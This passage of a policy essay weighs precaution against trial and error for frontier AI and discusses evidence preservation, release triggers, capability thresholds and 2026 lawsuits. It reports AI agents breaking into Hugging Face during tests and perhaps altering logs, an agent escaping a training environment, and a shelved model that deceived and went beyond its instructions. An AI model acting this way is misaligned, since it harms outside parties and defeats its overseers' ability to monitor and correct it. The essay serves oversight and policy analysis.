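| The exact model, with its instructions and tools | Whether the failure happens again in the same conditions | The developer retrains or deletes the model |
| Logs of the agent's actions and written reasoning | What it did, in what order and why | A system reset erases them, or the agent alters them |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | The developer keeps the finished model but not the earlier stages |
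| Test plans and results | What the developer checked and had reason to believe | Only a summary of the results survives |
| Earlier warnings and the replies to them | Who knew about the danger, and when | Staff delete messages, or nobody connects those of different teams |

The Hugging Face incident shows how easily logs can become unreliable. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of resets, and did not give the time of each action. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to systems that held some of the evidence. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited many messages but could not rule it out. Developers should therefore copy the logs in real time to a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

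Evidence also has to be preserved before anyone knows how serious an incident is, or it may be gone by the time an official asks for it, as happened with the Alaska Airlines flight. A serious alert could automatically trigger a save of the model, the logs and the related messages. Under the European code, developers keep records of a serious incident for at least five years, which is long enough for most inquiries but doesn't cover a near miss that nobody classified as serious.

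The model itself is the hardest record to preserve safely. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a system that had just broken into another company, but investigators would find it hard to test a proposed fix without the model that failed. They would need a secure facility, with no internet connection, where they could run it again.

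## When should a system be held back though no fault has been found?

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Airlines could learn from crashes because even the worst one left the rest of the industry flying. But Downer warns that safe airliners do not show that people can build safe reactors. The world's commercial reactors have run for a combined total of only about 20,000 years, across several different designs, so engineers have much less experience to learn from than they have with airliners. Regulators still act as if tests and models alone could show that a reactor is extremely reliable, a view Downer calls "deeply misleading". He thinks nuclear power would probably be politically untenable if governments took into account the possibility of a catastrophe, which could cost more than a trillion dollars.

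Unlike Downer, Perrow said which technologies people should give up. At the end of *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted technologies by how much harm their accidents could do and how expensive it would be to get the same benefits another way. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict shipping and research on recombinant DNA, and tolerate but improve aviation, chemical plants and fossil-fuel power stations.

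Whether his verdict on nuclear power is right depends heavily on what would be used instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Abandoning a technology because of its worst possible accident can leave people with one that kills more of them in ordinary use.

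AI as a whole does not fit into any one of Perrow's groups, because a spelling checker and a hacking agent have little in common. For a single new model, the alternative is usually the model people already have, so if the new one is held back for a few months, people lose only its improvements over the old one for that time. That loss could still be large if, for example, the new model would speed up medical research.

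### The argument for precaution

The case for holding back a system that has passed its tests rests on five premises:

1. A new kind of AI system may have a fault that nobody has thought of.
2. Tests cannot rule this out.
3. The first failure could be catastrophic and impossible to reverse.
4. Lessons from a failure come too late to prevent that failure.
5. Holding the system back would cost less than the harm it would prevent on average.

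If all five are true, the developer should wait even though nobody has found anything wrong. The first two are true of frontier AI, but also of almost every new machine, so by themselves they would justify banning nearly everything. The fourth is hard to dispute. People disagree mainly about the third and fifth.

Suppose a year's delay would cost $20 billion in lost benefits, and safety research during that year would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1 per cent to half a per cent. The delay would prevent $50 billion of harm on average, so it would be worthwhile. But if the initial chance was only one in 10,000 and the research halved it, the delay would prevent just $500 million of harm on average. Tests cannot show whether 1 per cent or one in 10,000 is closer to the truth. The delay also has to produce useful research or better safeguards, because otherwise it only postpones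 the risk.

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) addresses harms of this kind. Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for a rare event with extreme effects that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that companies have little reason to prevent such events, because the rest of society would bear most of the harm, and that proposed laws deal mainly with immediate risks. Kolt proposes five principles for regulators, together called "algorithmic preparedness". Broadly, regulators would look for dangers before they appear (anticipation), avoid relying on any one safeguard (diversification), choose rules that can keep up with the technology (scalability), revise those rules as they learn (experimentation) and give more weight to unlikely disasters (recalibrating risk).

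This is sensible advice for anyone who expects to be surprised, and much of it would be useful whatever the cause of the disaster. But it is mainly about how to design rules, so a regulator would still have to decide when to hold back a particular model. The term "black swan" can also be used as an excuse, much like "epistemic accident". Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a black swan, but notes that Taleb opposed calling it one.

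### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked what he called "trial without error", a rule under which nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm. Nobody can show this, so the rule would block everything new. It also leaves out the harm that new things could have prevented. Jogging slightly raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it in the long term, and a rule based only on the first effect would forbid exercise.

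Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing predicted dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. Anticipation makes sense for dangers that people understand well. He thought that when people can't tell what will go wrong, they should mostly invest in things that help in any emergency, such as knowledge, wealth and spare capacity. Downer's argument partly supports this view, because an epistemic accident is by definition one that nobody had good reason to anticipate.

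But trial and error works best when there are many small, separate trials, so that one mistake hurts few people and others can learn from it. Frontier AI doesn't work this way by default, because a handful of companies build the most capable models and each may give the same model to hundreds of millions of people. Provisional approval would make AI better suited to Wildavsky's method by keeping the first trial small.

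The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they expect society to have time to adapt, because businesses still have to turn those methods into products and people have to change how they work. They prefer resilience to restriction, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. One of their worries is that confining AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

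Two of their examples are the Flash Crash of 2010 and a tool from the company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the crash, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced new automatic halts for shares whose prices move too fast. The Epic tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a doctor who had done so usually already suspected an infection.

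Narayanan and Kapoor say difficulties like this are a major reason hospitals and other high-stakes users adopt complex AI slowly. That caution limits the damage, but in the sepsis case it did not keep a faulty tool away from patients. People could learn from both failures because the financial system and the hospitals survived them.

### What each side has to assume

The two sides make different assumptions about the first serious failure.

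| | Case for holding back | Case for trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Size | It could be too large to recover from | It will probably be small, and will give warning of anything worse |
| Speed | It could spread before anyone can respond | People will have time to notice it and adapt |
| Reversibility | People could not undo the most important harm | People can recall the system, repair the damage or compensate the victims |

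Stopping a system quickly matters most when the harm grows as it spreads. Suppose an agent does $1,000 of damage in its first hour and people need 24 hours to stop it. The total would be $24,000 at a steady rate, but about $16.8 billion if the agent copies itself so that each hour's damage is double the last. A company that can recall its model in a day may therefore be well prepared for steady damage but unable to contain damage that spreads this way.

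The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. The damage was limited, and other developers can learn from what OpenAI published. But OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until six days after the main break-in ended. The same delay would have allowed a faster-growing failure to do far more damage.

The incident is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that attacks other companies before its developer has released it. Their broader forecast may still be right, because one break-in is weak evidence of how quickly AI will change the economy.

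Trial and error seems the better policy for most chatbots and office tools, whose failures people can usually notice and correct. Precaution is more persuasive when a system could do great harm before anyone can stop it.

### Triggers that do not need a known fault

A regulator needs a way to decide which systems to hold back before anything has gone wrong. It could base a delay on four features: the scale of the possible harm, how hard that harm would be to reverse, how much the system can do without approval, and how much it differs from systems already in use.

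An update might make a shop's customer-service chatbot give shorter answers. A new agent might be able to run a hospital's computer network unsupervised for a month, though earlier agents needed a daily check.

| Trigger | Question for the regulator | Chatbot update | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How many people could one fault hurt, and how badly? | No delay: customers might get confusing answers | Delay: patients could miss urgent treatment |
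| Irreversibility | Could people undo the harm? | No delay: the shop can restore the old version | Delay until staff have working backups that the agent cannot reach |
| Autonomy | What can it do before a person checks? | No delay: it can only answer questions | Delay, or require daily checks at first |
| Distance | How far does it go beyond systems with a good record? | No delay: its abilities and tools are unchanged | Delay: no earlier agent has worked unsupervised for so long |

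All four triggers give the same result here, but each can go wrong if a regulator uses it alone. People can imagine a worldwide disaster from almost anything, as Ingham did when she suggested that SDF20 could kill every land plant. A regulator should therefore ask what abilities and access would let a system do so much harm, even if nobody can say why it would. Irreversibility is too broad, since every death and every leaked email is irreversible. A limit on autonomy can become meaningless if customers can give an approved model new tools.

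Distance from existing systems is the hardest to measure. Training GPT-4o on insecure code looked like a minor change, and so did the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A regulator would have to consider how much work went into a change, how the model's behaviour has changed, and how many people use it. Developers could also make ten small changes, none of which triggers a delay. To prevent this, the regulator could measure the distance from the last version with a long record of safe use rather than from last month's.

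A workable rule might be to delay a system if one failure could plausibly be both very large and hard to reverse. Autonomy and distance would then help determine how much evidence the developer must provide before going ahead. The developer would have to show that a failure would stay small whatever caused it, for example because the agent cannot reach the backups and staff have practised shutting it down. It would not have to prove that the system has no faults, a demand Wildavsky objected to in his criticism of precaution.

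This is easier to show than perfection, but it still relies on beliefs about the safeguards, which can also be false. OpenAI, for example, wrongly thought its test environment would contain its agents. A developer should therefore use several safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and have outsiders try to break them.

Scientists have paused research before without knowing of any harm from it. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. American authorities later relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared disasters did not happen. Supporters of precaution can point out that the pause was short and led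 to better safeguards, and critics can reply that the danger was probably exaggerated. The pause was easier to arrange than one in AI would be, because most of the researchers worked in universities and had no products to sell.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies already use one trigger that does not require a fault. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model that reaches a certain level of ability needs stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later that month, so the threshold changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

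In November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety research improves and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

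OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure and does not depend on a list of dangers, which helps when the danger is unknown. But it poorly indicates how autonomous a system is or how much harm it could do. For example, a model's perplexity stays the same when a customer connects it to a bank's payment system. Perplexity would be more useful as one measure of how much a model differs from earlier ones than as the only trigger for holding a system back.

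### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI has also cancelled a release, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), which made both faults more dangerous.

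OpenAI's decision not to release the model was costly and apparently a good one, but it was not precaution in the sense discussed here, because tests had found specific faults. If the company had released the model anyway and someone had been hurt, it could hardly have claimed to be surprised. The decision shows that a company may give up a product that fails its tests, but not what it would do with an equally powerful model that passed.

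OpenAI's pause in August is a closer example. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face incident, a known failure. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for hacking, which was only a sign of greater ability. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that this would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

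Some online commenters suspected the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. No particular evidence supports either theory, but outsiders could not rule them out. A regulator with access to the company's records could check, and could also make sure the company did not resume early because a competitor was catching up. OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

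### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer worried about a model can restrict it to its own staff. This prevents outsiders from misusing the model and limits how many people a fault can hurt directly, but the model can still do harm from inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal tests.

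Internal use can even be riskier in some ways. Developers may reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as OpenAI did in those tests. Staff may give it access to valuable code or use it to help build the next model. Fewer people outside the company can notice if something goes wrong.

Any rule about holding a model back therefore has to specify the stage at which it applies. A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but a requirement to show adequate containment before testing might have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published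 in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The research safeguards matter most for an unforeseen failure, because people know least about the model at that stage.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are also creating a public nuisance.

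Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself
- creating AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of people
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers could lose control of

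The last two resemble things that have already happened, so a court could examine them much as it would any other alleged harm. The first two would be unlawful even if nobody had found a fault in the system. No court had ruled on the claims by the day after the filing.

The complaint quotes the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. His warning is too general to prove that a company should have foreseen a particular failure. It better supports precaution, which depends on how bad the outcome could be and does not require anyone to identify the fault in advance. But it is one person's estimate about the whole future of AI, and it cannot show that the next model is too dangerous to build.

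The order the groups want also seems too broad. If it covered every new model, it would stop a safer replacement for an existing chatbot along with a dangerous new agent. It would also bind only the five companies, so developers elsewhere could keep developing new models. In its own case against OpenAI, Florida has made a narrower request, that a judge bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). Florida's condition is more practical, because a court can check whether an overseer exists, while nobody yet has a reliable test of a model's values.

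Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but that carries its own legal risk. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Whatever the merits of that claim, a cautious company has good reason to want a law that sets the conditions for everyone, so it doesn't have to choose between pausing alone and arranging a pause with its competitors.
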